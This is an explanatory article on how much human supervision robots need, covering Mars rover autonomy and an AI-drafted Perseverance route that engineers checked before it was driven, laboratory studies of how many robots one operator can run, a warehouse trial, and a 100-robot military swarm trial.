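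The first reason depends on distance. The same slides describe Resource Prospector, a planned Moon rover with a delay of 10 seconds each way. It would have relied on human drivers more than the Mars rovers do, because people can work interactively with a delay that short. The slides list conditions that call for autonomy, including decisions that must be made faster than the link allows, and decisions that are better made with the full data on board than with the small part that reaches Earth. Both conditions apply when a Mars rover steers around a rock. They usually don't apply to choosing which rock to drill, because that decision can wait until the next day.

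JPL's handling of Perseverance illustrates the second reason. When the rover landed, AutoNav could not attempt slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit engineers had based on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. That limit worked well for three years on the crater floor. Between March and May 2024, the rover reached steeper and rockier ground and could not use AutoNav at all for about two months. A team ran many simulations before raising the limits, and also rewrote parts of the software, which the rover began using in August 2025. Some of the new features still stayed off, because engineers had taken motors out of the rover's full-size twin on Earth for another test and couldn't finish testing the features.

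JPL also changes Perseverance's software less often than Curiosity's. Curiosity received 13 small patches in its first ten years, about one every nine months, while Perseverance has received about one every 30 months. Maimone and colleagues attribute this partly to a requirement that Perseverance still be working when a future lander comes to collect its rock samples.

A rough calculation shows why such caution can be reasonable. JPL expects the rover's systems to last until at least 2031, which leaves some 1,400 sols. If every sol is worth the same, leaving a decision to the rover to save one sol is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the rover through that decision is below about 1 in 1,400. The samples make the rover worth more than its remaining working time, so the real threshold should be lower. It takes a great deal of driving to show that a risk is that small, and by then the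 rover has fewer sols left to lose.

Sending a decision to Earth can delay the rover by more than one sol. On sol 390, a software bug reset the rover in the middle of a drive. The engineers gave their only "No-Go" of the 2022 campaign while they restored the information the rover had lost, and it didn't drive again until sol 395. In January 2025, wildfires near JPL stopped operations for twelve days.

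Planners also misjudge the ground. In autumn 2024 they expected an easy climb up a moderate slope toward the crater rim, because the soil looked like soil that both rovers had crossed before. The wheels slipped badly, and a simple onboard check of the rover's limits stopped one drive after another, which protected the rover from the planners' mistake. The planners then noticed rocks showing through on the north side of the hill, guessed that the wheels would grip better there, and got the rover up.

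A few weeks later, the check itself stopped two drives. The rover measures its slip by tracking features in its pictures, and one stretch of ground was too plain for the tracking to work. The planners switched off the normal rule and required only one successful measurement every 20 meters. They knew that the rover could free itself after 20 meters of spinning its wheels, and the ground had been firm. The software could detect that its measurements were failing, but people who knew the design of the wheels had to work out how much failure was safe.

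### What autonomy costs the people who build it

Cost and the wishes of the people involved also matter. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals, each from a different company, in November 2023. The participants broadly supported more autonomy but disagreed sharply about whether it pays. One compared it to "spending $100 to save a nickel" and called humans "the cheapest computers that we have." Another expected autonomy in satellite repair to pay off heavily later, because the alternative was to hire and train staff for something that rarely happens. These views are compatible, because software that is expensive to write can be copied cheaply across a fleet of satellites, while a single rover has to justify the whole expense.

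Several participants distrusted the human operator more than the machine. One didn't want people "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and burning all the propellant. One company still let operators abort its robot's work so that customers and others would trust the system, although the participant said that an abort at the wrong moment could increase the risk. Another participant had given astronauts a part in an operation that didn't need them, so that they would feel involved on a long mission.

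Five interviews are too few to show how common any of these views are. Most of the participants were engineers who had become managers, and only one had worked as a spacecraft operator, so the complaints about operators come mainly from people who supervise them. One researcher coded all the transcripts. The abort button is still useful evidence, because one case is enough to show that a company can make its robot less safe by adding human control for reassurance. An engineer who adds an intervention should be able to say which failure it would prevent.

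### Plans written by an AI model

In December 2025, JPL tried automating part of the work done on Earth. Its engineers gave Anthropic's AI model Claude orbital images, slope data, and what they had learned from years of driving. Claude identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-meter segments into a route, and criticized and revised its own work. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, it wrote the waypoints as commands in Rover Markup Language, a format made for Mars rovers.

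The engineers ran these commands through JPL's simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, then reviewed the route themselves and made small changes. Ground-level pictures, which Claude hadn't seen, showed sand ripples more clearly on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the planners divided the route there more finely. Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10.

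JPL said an AI had planned the route "without the input of human route planners," which describes the first draft better than the plan the rover received. The rover also kept its usual protections. An animation of the second drive shows its AutoNav software evaluating possible paths between the waypoints, so Claude took over work from the human planners but not from AutoNav. Route planning was a sensible place to try a new and unpredictable component, because a bad waypoint could do harm only if a simulation, a human reviewer and the rover's obstacle avoidance all failed to prevent it. Given these checks, two successful drives are weak evidence of how good the waypoints were.

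Anthropic, which sells the model, reports that the engineers expect it to halve the time they spend on route planning. The team that drives Perseverance and operates its arm and drill has had up to 60 engineers. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left, shrinking the team by more than half, and the budget allowed JPL to replace only 40 percent of them. A smaller team has more reason to let the model write the plan, but it also has fewer people to notice what the model missed.

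The rover stopped between the two craters in 2022 when it lost track of its position, so faster planning wouldn't have helped. Until recently, only people could fix that, by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. On February 2, 2026, Perseverance did the matching itself after a 159-meter drive. This needed a fast commercial processor sent to support the mission's helicopter, but radiation had damaged the processor's memory. Maimone and colleagues describe how engineers blocked off the parts of the memory they knew were faulty and had the rover repeat the calculation, accepting an answer only if two runs agreed to within about 10 centimeters. The first run failed, the next two gave identical positions, and the rover used the result to update its estimate of where it was. A second test two weeks later also worked.

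The comparison catches random memory errors, but it would miss a mistake in the orbital map or in the method, because both runs would produce the same wrong position. If the method proves reliable, engineers will be able to plan drives of a kilometer or more at a time, which will lengthen the rover's neglect time and give them fewer chances to notice a problem.

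## Experiments that measured how many robots one person can run

Perseverance has had up to 60 engineers to drive it and operate its arm. Companies that run delivery robots or drones want one operator to look after many machines. Between 2003 and 2011, researchers at Brigham Young University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Carnegie Mellon University tried to work out how many robots one person could run, a number known as fan-out. They derived a formula for it and tested the formula mostly on students who steered simulated robots around mazes. The formula explained fairly well what makes fan-out rise or fall, but it was much worse at predicting the number for a particular team.

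### Deriving the formula

Imagine a robot that can run alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time, NT) and then needs 20 seconds of attention (its interaction time, IT). The robot takes up 20 of every 80 seconds, a quarter of the operator's time, so one operator can run four such robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this quarter the robot's attention demand and defined fan-out (FO) as one divided by it:

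FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1 = 60 / 20 + 1 = 4

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explained the same formula by dividing up the operator's time. While robot A runs alone for 60 seconds, the operator can spend 20 seconds each on robots B, C and D, then return to A just as it needs attention. NT / IT is 60 / 20, which gives the three other robots, and the added 1 is A. A fifth robot would need another 20 seconds, which the operator doesn't have.

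In a mixed team, too, the operator must be able to leave each robot long enough to deal with all the others. If someone replaces robot D with one that the operator can leave for only 30 seconds, the operator can no longer run the whole team, because A, B and C together need 60 seconds of the operator's time.

Engineers can raise fan-out by lengthening the neglect time or shortening the interaction time, but changing one often affects the other. Olsen and Goodrich gave the example of a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might run by itself for a long time, but writing the logic could take the operator long enough to cancel the benefit. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but a slower robot is less useful for most jobs. Neglect time also depends on the number of obstacles and on how much loss of performance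 is considered acceptable. A fan-out of 4 therefore applies only to a particular kind of robot, set of controls, environment and performance standard.

The example also depends on each robot needing help exactly when the operator finishes with the previous one. If many robots request help at once, as driverless taxis did during a blackout in San Francisco, average times are a poor guide to how long each will wait.

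### Counting the robots that are moving

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tried to check the formula against how people behaved. At first they measured neglect time without an operator. They put a simulated robot at a random spot in a maze, gave it a random goal, and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that people redirected a robot as soon as they saw it heading for a dead end, well before it got stuck. They also gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it to get around obstacles by itself. The time a robot actually runs alone therefore depends on the operator as well as on the robot and the maze.

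They therefore switched to *activity time* (AT), the time from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. It differs from neglect time because a robot can be working while the operator is still watching or steering it. If O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also working, then:

AT = O × IT + NT, and FO = AT / IT

A driver steers a car while it moves, so O is close to 1, and can hardly look away, so NT is close to 0. Activity time then equals interaction time, and fan-out is 1. At the other extreme, a factory robot stands idle during a day of setup, so O is 0, but it may then run for months.

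This version agrees with the earlier formula when O is 1. In the example above, activity time would then be 80 seconds and fan-out 4. If the robots stand still while they get their instructions, activity time is 60 seconds and the new formula gives 3. The operator still has four robots in rotation, but one is always standing still, so only three are working at any moment. A reported fan-out may therefore count either all the robots in rotation or only those working at any moment.

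Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving each person far more robots than anyone could use and counting, at regular intervals, how many were moving. This took much less work than repeating the task with every possible team size to find where performance levels off. They could not measure interaction time directly, because operators spend most of it thinking. An operator has to choose a robot, remember what it was doing and work out what is wrong before giving a command. So they calculated interaction time by dividing activity time by the measured fan-out, and called the result "interaction effort" to avoid claiming that it was an exact time.

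Their experiment used three kinds of simulated robot. *Simple* robots drove straight toward a marker that the operator dragged around the screen, and stopped at any obstacle. *Bounce* robots bounced off obstacles and kept going as long as they could get closer to the marker. *Plan* robots detected all the obstacles within a certain distance and planned a way around them. All three had the same controls, so the interaction effort should also be the same if the formula was right.

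Olsen and Wood paid their first participants simply for taking part. These participants often made little effort, and their fan-out was low even when the videotapes showed they could do better. So Olsen and Wood held races instead, in which eight people sat in a room with identical mazes and competed for cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots and had to find 10 targets, and each part of the maze stayed hidden until a robot visited it. The table gives the results for mazes with more and fewer obstacles.

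| Robot and density of obstacles | Fan-out (robots moving) | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounce, 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plan, 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple, 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce, 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan, 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

With the denser obstacles, fan-out was more than three times as high for the planning robots as for the simple ones, while interaction effort stayed at about 3. Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference in interaction effort between the robots and took this as support for the formula. Removing some of the obstacles raised the planning robots' fan-out from about 5 to about 9, with no change to the robots or the controls.

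Some of this agreement is just arithmetic. Each command starts one period of activity, so the average number of robots moving must equal the average length of a period divided by the average gap between commands. The "interaction effort" is therefore the average gap between commands. The races did show that people gave commands at about the same rate whichever robots they had, so more robots were moving at once when each got further on a command. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the formula can predict fan-out in advance.

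The interface also affected fan-out. When Olsen and Wood reduced the screen resolution so that people had to scroll around the maze, interaction effort rose by 25 to 46 percent, depending on the robot, and the planning robots' fan-out fell from 5.11 to 3.97.

They also varied the robots' speed, and the results are a good reason not to treat fan-out as a measure of output. People kept an average of 4.44 bounce robots moving at the slowest speed, but only 1.62 at five times that speed. Together, though, the 1.62 fast robots cover nearly twice as much ground as the 4.44 slow ones.

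All these figures come from motivated people whose robots never crashed, fell into holes or ran into each other. Olsen and Wood expected people to trust real robots less and therefore leave them alone for shorter periods.

### How performance falls when nobody is watching

Crandall and colleagues wanted to estimate neglect and interaction times without testing teams of every size, so they used a secondary task to keep people away from a robot. Forty students guided a simulated robot through mazes. When a student was satisfied with the robot's progress, they clicked a button and had to either guide a separate robot or add and subtract two-digit numbers. The software kept them from returning for a set time of 5 to 60 seconds, depending on the type of control.

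Throughout, the software compared the robot's progress toward its goal with the most it could have made at top speed. This produced one curve showing how performance fell while the student was busy elsewhere, and another showing how it recovered once the student came back. The researchers chose the lowest performance they would accept, and could then read the neglect time off the first curve and the interaction time off the second. The recovery curve often started flat or dipped at first, because a returning student needed a few seconds to work out what the robot was doing.

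The students could steer a robot with a joystick while it avoided obstacles, tell it what to do at the next junction, or give it a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds of neglect, the waypoint robots were still working at about 40 percent of capacity, while the others were at or near zero. However, the waypoint robots reached a lower peak than the others while a student was attending to them.

Eight students then repeated the comparison with a real robot in a condemned building, playing Tetris as the secondary task. The waypoint robot again tolerated neglect better, but its advantage was smaller than in the simulation. The real robot couldn't always locate itself accurately, so a waypoint that a student had placed correctly on the map could end up in the wrong place in the building.

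Crandall and colleagues tested whether the curves could predict how a team would do. They measured the curves with 13 people, used them to calculate how long various teams of three simulated robots would take to collect nine goals, and had 24 other people run those teams. The predictions were close in simple mazes, and they ranked the teams from best to worst almost exactly right, which is accurate enough for choosing between designs.

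In complex mazes, some teams finished much faster than predicted. Most or all of the robots in these teams needed instructions at every junction, which gave people far more work than they could do. The participants coped by spreading the robots around the maze and ignoring each one until a goal appeared nearby. This worked because any robot could collect any goal, but the calculation treated the robots as independent. A delivery company could similarly send whichever robot is closest, but not once the robots are carrying orders for particular customers.

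### Robots that wait

In both versions of the formula, a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the earlier example waits an average of 20 seconds for attention, fan-out falls from 4 to 2.5, because 60 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 2.5. Even a 10-second wait lowers it to 3.

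Cummings and Mitchell described several sources of delay. A robot may have to wait while the operator deals with another one, because people can solve only one complicated problem at a time. An overworked or bored operator may also take from seconds to minutes to notice that a robot is in trouble. Once the operator turns to the robot, they have to rebuild their awareness of where it was going, what has gone wrong and what they had planned to do about it. Cummings and Mitchell counted this last delay as part of the interaction time because their software could record when someone selected a drone, but not when that person understood what was happening to it.

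They measured the delays with twelve people, nine of whom had some flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. The drones flew their own routes, and the operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened. Three people used each of these four displays:

- a text table of the drones' schedules, which the operator had to compare line by line
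- a colored timeline of the same information
- a timeline that also marked busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds

Each operator did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Time in queues averaged 35 seconds, while time lost because the operator hadn't noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds. Slowness to notice problems accounted for 63 percent of the delay in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Typically, an operator forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a danger zone without trying to redirect it.

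Including the waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by 36 percent with the most automated display, and by up to 67 percent with the others. The people who received suggestions from the software did surprisingly badly. When they had nothing urgent to do, they got absorbed in smoothing out busy periods the software had predicted, and failed to notice drones that needed them right away. Following a suggestion sometimes solved one scheduling conflict and created another. In the harder session, they couldn't effectively control even their four drones.

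Three people per display are too few to show which display is best. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission, which probably made it harder to keep up. The researchers counted an operator as slow to notice a drone whenever it needed attention and the operator took no action, even if the operator was thinking hard about it. The basic finding still holds that drones spent a lot of time waiting, even with software that did most of the work. Cummings and Mitchell presented their formula only as a more cautious upper limit, so the number of drones a person can run well may be even lower.

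### Why an operator can run more robots than the formula gives

Adding waiting time to interaction time counts every wait as lost time for the operator. That is correct when the operator is idle and unaware of a problem, but not when robots are queued, because a queued robot is waiting while the operator helps another.

Suppose the operator with four robots takes on a fifth. Each robot now works alone for 60 seconds, waits for 20 and gets 20 seconds of help. The operator is always busy and is running five robots, although the corrected formula gives 2.5. The fifth robot adds no output, because five robots that work alone for 60 of every 100 seconds do as much as four that work alone for 60 of every 80. Both groups do the work of three robots working without interruption. The number of robots a person can run therefore depends on how much waiting is acceptable.

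This helps explain a result that seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell's. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau, 2007), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon, found that the maximum team size is always at least the fan-out estimate. The estimate comes from an ideal case in which every robot needs the same amount of help at regular intervals. In practice these times vary, so Mau concluded that the estimate is really a lower limit on team size, not an upper one. A likely reason is that irregular timing leaves moments when none of the four robots needs help, so the operator can help a fifth.

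The order in which the operator helps the robots also affects how long they wait. Suppose one robot needs 60 seconds of help and another needs 10. If the operator starts with the longer job, the other robot waits for a minute, but if the operator starts with the shorter one, the wait is only 10 seconds. *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, by Mau and Dolan, presents a more elaborate rule of this kind to reduce the total time that robots stand idle. *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau and Dolan, 2007) reports that simulated robots surveying an area covered ground much faster under the pair's rule than when the operator helped robots in the order they asked. The choice of rule could also change how many robots one person could manage.

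These results come from mathematics and simulation, and show what helping robots in a better order could achieve if the operator knew which robots needed help and for how long. In the drone experiment, most of the waiting occurred because operators were slow to notice that a drone needed help. A better order doesn't shorten that wait unless the robot or its software can detect the problem and call for attention.

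### When more robots made the team worse

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, had twelve people run teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a building whose layout was unknown at the start. Each time a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a given city on a map of the United States, which stood in for recognizing something on camera. When time ran out, a simulated explosion destroyed the building and any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

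The number of objects rose with team size up to six robots, then leveled off. But teams of six or eight lost clearly more robots than teams of two or four, so the best size was between four and six. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reported the same result from a later experiment with 16 people.

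Crandall and Cummings then tried to predict this best size from measurements of a single team size. The answer from the basic formula, NT / IT + 1, rose almost in step with the size of the team they measured, because people changed how they worked. With two robots, they had time to attend to each one and often changed its route before it arrived. With eight, they mostly let a robot finish its trip, and the trips were longer because the robots went deeper into the building. Neglect time therefore rose sharply with team size, while interaction time changed by only about two seconds.

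The version with waiting time gave more consistent answers, but they were too low. The other two methods that Crandall and Cummings tested also failed to predict the best team size consistently. This is a serious problem for anyone using the formula to decide how many operators to hire. Measurements from a team of two robots won't show how people will behave with six, and a company that has already tried six has less need for the formula.

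In the 2011 experiment, operators with eight robots would probably have scored better by leaving two outside, but only three of the 16 used fewer robots than they had. Most sent too many into the building and then spent the last minute hurrying them out again, often without an object. So it isn't safe to assume that operators given a large team will use only as many robots as they can handle.

Crandall, Cummings and their colleagues also tested whether a computer could choose the next robot better than a person. They used the first experiment to calculate the best order in which to help eight robots, and predicted that following it would add nearly three points to the score. Twelve new people used three versions of the system. In one they chose the robots themselves, in another the software highlighted its recommendation, and in the last the software chose for them. The differences in score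 were not statistically significant, and the average was lowest when the software chose. In that version, people spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot, apparently because they had to work out what was happening to a robot they hadn't picked.

A computer upgrade between the two experiments made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive. This cut the average time to find a city from 20 seconds to 15 and made the original predictions wrong. Since such a small change in equipment had this effect, there is little reason to expect a fan-out figure from a laboratory to hold for a different robot on a real street.

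### Spare capacity

Hancock, Mouloua and colleagues (2007), in *Provocation*, objected to the search for the best ratio of drones to operators. They argued that one drone per operator is preferable because pressure for more is bound to overload people and lead to confused responses. They said that their arguments applied in principle to all remote vehicles.

The maze experiments support the warning about overload, but not a limit of one robot for every kind of work, since teams of four to six scored better than teams of two. That result depends on the scoring, in which a lost robot canceled out just one collected object. If it had canceled out ten, the smaller teams would have done much better by comparison. On a sidewalk, where the worst outcome is an injured person and the benefit is a delivered meal, the best team is probably smaller than the one that maximizes deliveries.

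Another reason to stop short of the maximum is that the operator's performance may suffer. In the original example, an operator who runs four robots is busy 100 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Each robot in the example takes up 25 percent, so a 70 percent limit allows 2.8 robots, which in practice means two. Running two would leave half the operator's time free for whatever goes wrong.

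*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, a Brigham Young study by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, compared 16 people working alone with 32 working in pairs. They searched simulated buildings for bombs with six robots, and some participants also had eight robots that cleared mines. Each person in a pair ran over 35 percent fewer robots than someone working alone. In the harder version with mines, people in pairs also answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander and reported 36 percent less mental activity.

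Whetten and colleagues concluded that a lower fan-out doesn't always mean worse performance, but their evidence is weak. When people searched only for bombs, those in pairs found an average of 3.56 each, against 5 for people working alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real drop of that size. The number of mines found per person fell from 28 for people working alone to about 15 for those in pairs. Whetten and colleagues' explanation is that most of the mines were near the doors and the rest were hard to find. A pair searching for bombs also had only six robots and five buildings to share, so a second person couldn't have doubled the output. The study does show fairly clearly that sharing the robots made the work easier. Pairs in which one person concentrated on the mines also tended to find more of them.

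Whetten and colleagues built a simulation to explore what people could do with the spare time. The team did best when the operator used only half of their capacity, and two operators with five robots each did better than one with ten, even after a 20 percent penalty for coordination. The one-half figure is not a reliable guide, because the simulation left out mistakes and the cost of switching between robots, and extra attention always improved a robot until it reached its best performance. But it is plausible that spare capacity helps, because an operator at maximum fan-out returns to each robot only when its performance has dropped to the lowest acceptable level, while one with spare time can return sooner.

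The teams in these experiments had at most 18 robots, whereas one person later supervised 100 or more in a military trial.

### A warehouse test in 2026

Software has since improved enough to do all the driving in some places. In *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (2026), Robinson, Ramtoula and colleagues removed the sensors from four robots and had a central computer drive them over Wi-Fi, using pictures from 30 fixed cameras. For comparison, a person watching the same camera feeds drove one robot from one point to another and back.

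The researchers report that the software was 5.1 percent slower than the human driver with its planning pauses included and 1.5 percent slower without them. The listed round trips averaged 110.8 seconds for the software and 109.2 seconds for the person, which matches the 1.5 percent figure. The 5.1 percent figure comes from adding four seconds of planning, although the paper also says that the listed times already include those seconds. The gap is small either way, but the person drove the empty route only once. With two other robots moving around the warehouse, the software averaged 117.7 seconds and the person 113.0, over three trips each.

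The software had the advantage of being able to drive several robots at once, which the researchers found too demanding for one human operator. They don't report times for anyone attempting it. In a separate 45-minute run, the four robots completed 76 trips and covered 1.3 kilometers. People had to intervene four times. Two interventions followed collisions, which stopped after the researchers adjusted the steering software. In the other two cases, the system misinterpreted the camera images and halted the robot.

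Four robots ran for 45 minutes with four interventions, or one for every 45 minutes of a robot's time. If each intervention took a minute, the basic formula would give a fan-out of 46. That figure would be a poor basis for staffing a warehouse, because four interventions are too few to show how often they would happen over months, and the researchers kept everything except the robots out of the test area. The formula also counts a collision as one more minute of the operator's time, regardless of what the robot hit.

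## One person supervising more than 100 robots in a military trial

In Crandall and Cummings's laboratory experiment, one person did best with four to six robots. In November 2021, a single operator at Fort Campbell, an American army base, sent out 103 robots, some of them simulated, during a two-hour shift. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with "Yes!" The two results are compatible because the operator at Fort Campbell could give one command to a group of robots, while software and other people dealt with most problems with individual robots.

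### The trial at Fort Campbell

The trial was part of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a program that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2017. Its goal was to let infantry units use swarms of upwards of 250 drones in cities, according to *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021). A swarm here means a large group of robots that work together. The program's organizers, quoted in MilitaryLeak's *US Army 101st Airborne Division Hosts Final Field Experiment* (2021), didn't want 100 to 250 soldiers "running around with joysticks in their hands, heads down."

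Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each led a team that built a swarm, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). Adams and colleagues worked on the Raytheon team, whose robots were small rovers and drones costing about $750 to $3,900 each. The last of six field exercises took place at Fort Campbell, in a mock town the Army uses for training.

The robots had to search the town for information, find a target and secure it. Printed square codes stood in for everything of interest, including enemy fighters and explosives. A robot's camera read the code and its software looked up what the code represented. Some codes came with a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralize" a robot. A neutralized robot had to go to a medic or back to the launch area before rejoining the mission.

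### What the operator did and what the robots decided

The operator wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the robots. The headset displayed a three-dimensional model of the town, with symbols for the robots and what they had found. Before the shift, the team had written a mission plan in several phases and tested it in simulation. The operator started each phase by pressing a virtual button. On November 16, the day with 103 robots, the plan began with eight instructions, each sent to several robots.

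The team called these prepared instructions *tactics*. To inspect a building, for example, the operator could point to it in the model and choose "Surveil." A central program called the dispatcher then picked nearby robots with the right cameras. Each robot planned its own route and steered around obstacles. If a drone's battery ran low, another drone could take over its task. When they finished, drones flew back to the launch area, while rovers waited where they were for a new assignment.

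Large launches often caused traffic jams. A blocked robot first tried to find its own way out. If it failed, the operator could "nudge" it, which made it move a set distance and plan a new route. A nudged drone, for instance, climbed. The operator could also stop robots, call them back, or choose particular ones for a task.

The robots made many small decisions about routes and obstacles, and the dispatcher usually decided which robots to send. People defined the mission, wrote the plan and the tactics, and chose when to start each phase and how to respond to what the robots found.

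### How effort grows with the number of robots

In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis distinguish tasks by how the operator's effort grows as robots are added. They borrow computer scientists' notation for how a program's running time grows with the size of a problem, with *n* as the number of robots. The times in the table are invented, and assume that a command takes 20 seconds and, in the last row, that every pair of robots needs one command to coordinate it.

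| Operator's effort | Example | 10 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant, O(1) | Drawing the area to search on a map | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Grows in proportion, O(*n*) | Setting waypoints for each robot | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Grows faster, O(>*n*) | Timing the robots' routes for a simultaneous attack | 15 minutes | 27.5 hours |

An operator's effort grows faster than the number of robots when the robots depend on each other. If two robots are pushing a box and one pushes its corner too far, the operator has to move the other robot to straighten the box, and then the first robot needs attention again.

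In the maze experiments, the operator's effort mostly grew in proportion to the number of robots, because each robot needed its own instructions. At Fort Campbell, one command could send out ten robots. If that command took 20 seconds, it averaged two seconds per robot, so the operator could start far more robots than someone who had to instruct each one.

The operators at Fort Campbell also struggled when they had to select robots one at a time. The display included both real and simulated robots, and the dispatcher assigned either kind to a task. During one shift, an operator had to launch only simulated drones, because starting a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew nearby. That operator later described feeling "red lined" when picking robots individually. Both operators said that individual selection raised their workload, and one added that it left no attention for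 anything else.

Group commands also give the operator less control. Sycara and Lewis point out that swarms are hard to redirect because designers have fixed most of their behavior in advance. In one of their experiments, 32 people guided a simulated swarm that collected information appearing at random places. A program written for the task did better than the people in open surroundings. But as obstacles and walls were added, people who could select groups of robots and change their behavior did better than the program. A person can therefore improve a swarm's work without steering each robot, at least where the swarm's preset behavior doesn't suit the surroundings.

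*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes another way of commanding a group, which its developers used in OFFSET. On a touchscreen, the operator draws where the robots should gather, and the rovers spread out to match the drawing. Drawing takes no longer for 100 rovers than for ten. But the drawing doesn't specify which rover goes where, so the method suits only interchangeable robots.

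Some work grows with the number of robots, whatever the operator does. Flat batteries, blocked paths and breakdowns happen to individual machines, so a swarm of 100 will have about ten times as many as a swarm of ten. Someone or something has to fix these problems, or the affected robots stay idle.

### Estimating workload from heartbeat and speech

Adams and colleagues measured the workload of two operators over twelve shifts. During four of these shifts, rain kept the team in a hotel conference room, where it used only simulated robots. The operators wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter on the table measured noise.

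Every five seconds, software estimated the load on the operator's thinking, hearing, speech and body. It used neural networks trained in an earlier laboratory experiment, in which one person supervised a single simulated aircraft. The team couldn't fit an eye tracker into the headset, so for vision it used an average value from a model of that earlier task. The software combined these values into a score from 0 to 100. Based on earlier experiments, a score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload, meaning too little to do.

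Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1 percent) reached the overload threshold. Each score covered five seconds, so those 377 add up to about 31 minutes out of about 17 hours. The highest score was 70.2, and no score was low enough to count as underload.

The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, on November 17. The number of robots wasn't the main cause, since the operator was trying to get commands through to just 30 simulated robots, over a communications network that kept failing that day.

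The day before, visitors had watched the team try to launch all 91 of its real robots at once. In the 35 minutes before most of them left, 16 percent of the scores counted as overload. The operator normally waited for the robots to clear their own traffic jams, but with an audience watching, he or she began issuing extra commands early to get them moving. After most of the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated robots, yet the share of overload scores fell to less than 5 percent.

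Stress probably raised some of these scores. Before the visitors' shift, the operator rated their stress seven out of seven, and the software estimated a heavy physical load even though the operator was hardly exerting themselves. Stress speeds up the heart and breathing, which the software partly counted as physical effort.

Other errors could have made the scores too low. The team used an average value for vision, so the score could not rise when the display became crowded. Yet one operator thought that vision contributed most to their workload. The noise meter also kept failing. In the five shifts with any usable noise readings, only 22 percent of the data points were good, and the team replaced the rest with random values around the average. Noise affected the estimates for both hearing and thinking.

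The 3.1 percent is therefore a rough figure. The scores are more useful for comparing moments within a shift, because they generally rose when operators issued many commands or dealt with faults.

The experimenter also asked the operators to rate their workload about every ten minutes. These ratings were generally lower than the software's estimates, but they could easily miss short peaks. On November 17, only one of the planned questions fell during a period of high estimated workload, and in the confusion nobody asked it.

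### How far the result extends

Both operators had helped develop the system since 2017 and spent several hours a week using its controls. They could fix the display themselves during a shift. Their results don't show how a soldier or a delivery company dispatcher would manage after ordinary training.

The operator used 103 different robots over the course of the shift, but they were not all working at once. At least 12 of them must have been simulated, since the team had only 91 real ones ready. Simulated robots were easier to supervise because they always carried out their commands and never got stuck. Two days later the team used 110 different robots, but two operators had divided the town between them.

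The operators also had a lot of help. Other people changed the drones' batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Safety spotters watched the robots in the field, a colleague ran the dispatcher, and a team leader told the operator what to do next. Another team's paper, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), describes five separate roles, including a commander who planned the mission, an operator who turned the plan into tactics, and an engineer responsible for the swarm's health. A company using the trial to estimate its labor costs would have to count everyone who kept the swarm running, as well as the person commanding it.

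Many robots failed or did nothing for long periods. On November 17, wind gusts reached 28 miles per hour and some of the older drones fell out of the sky. Network delays sometimes left the positions on the display at least half a minute out of date, which one operator called "flying blind." The mission could continue because other robots could often replace the ones that had failed, and because the mock town had no residents. Having spare drones would not make it acceptable for a delivery company's drones to fall onto a busy street.

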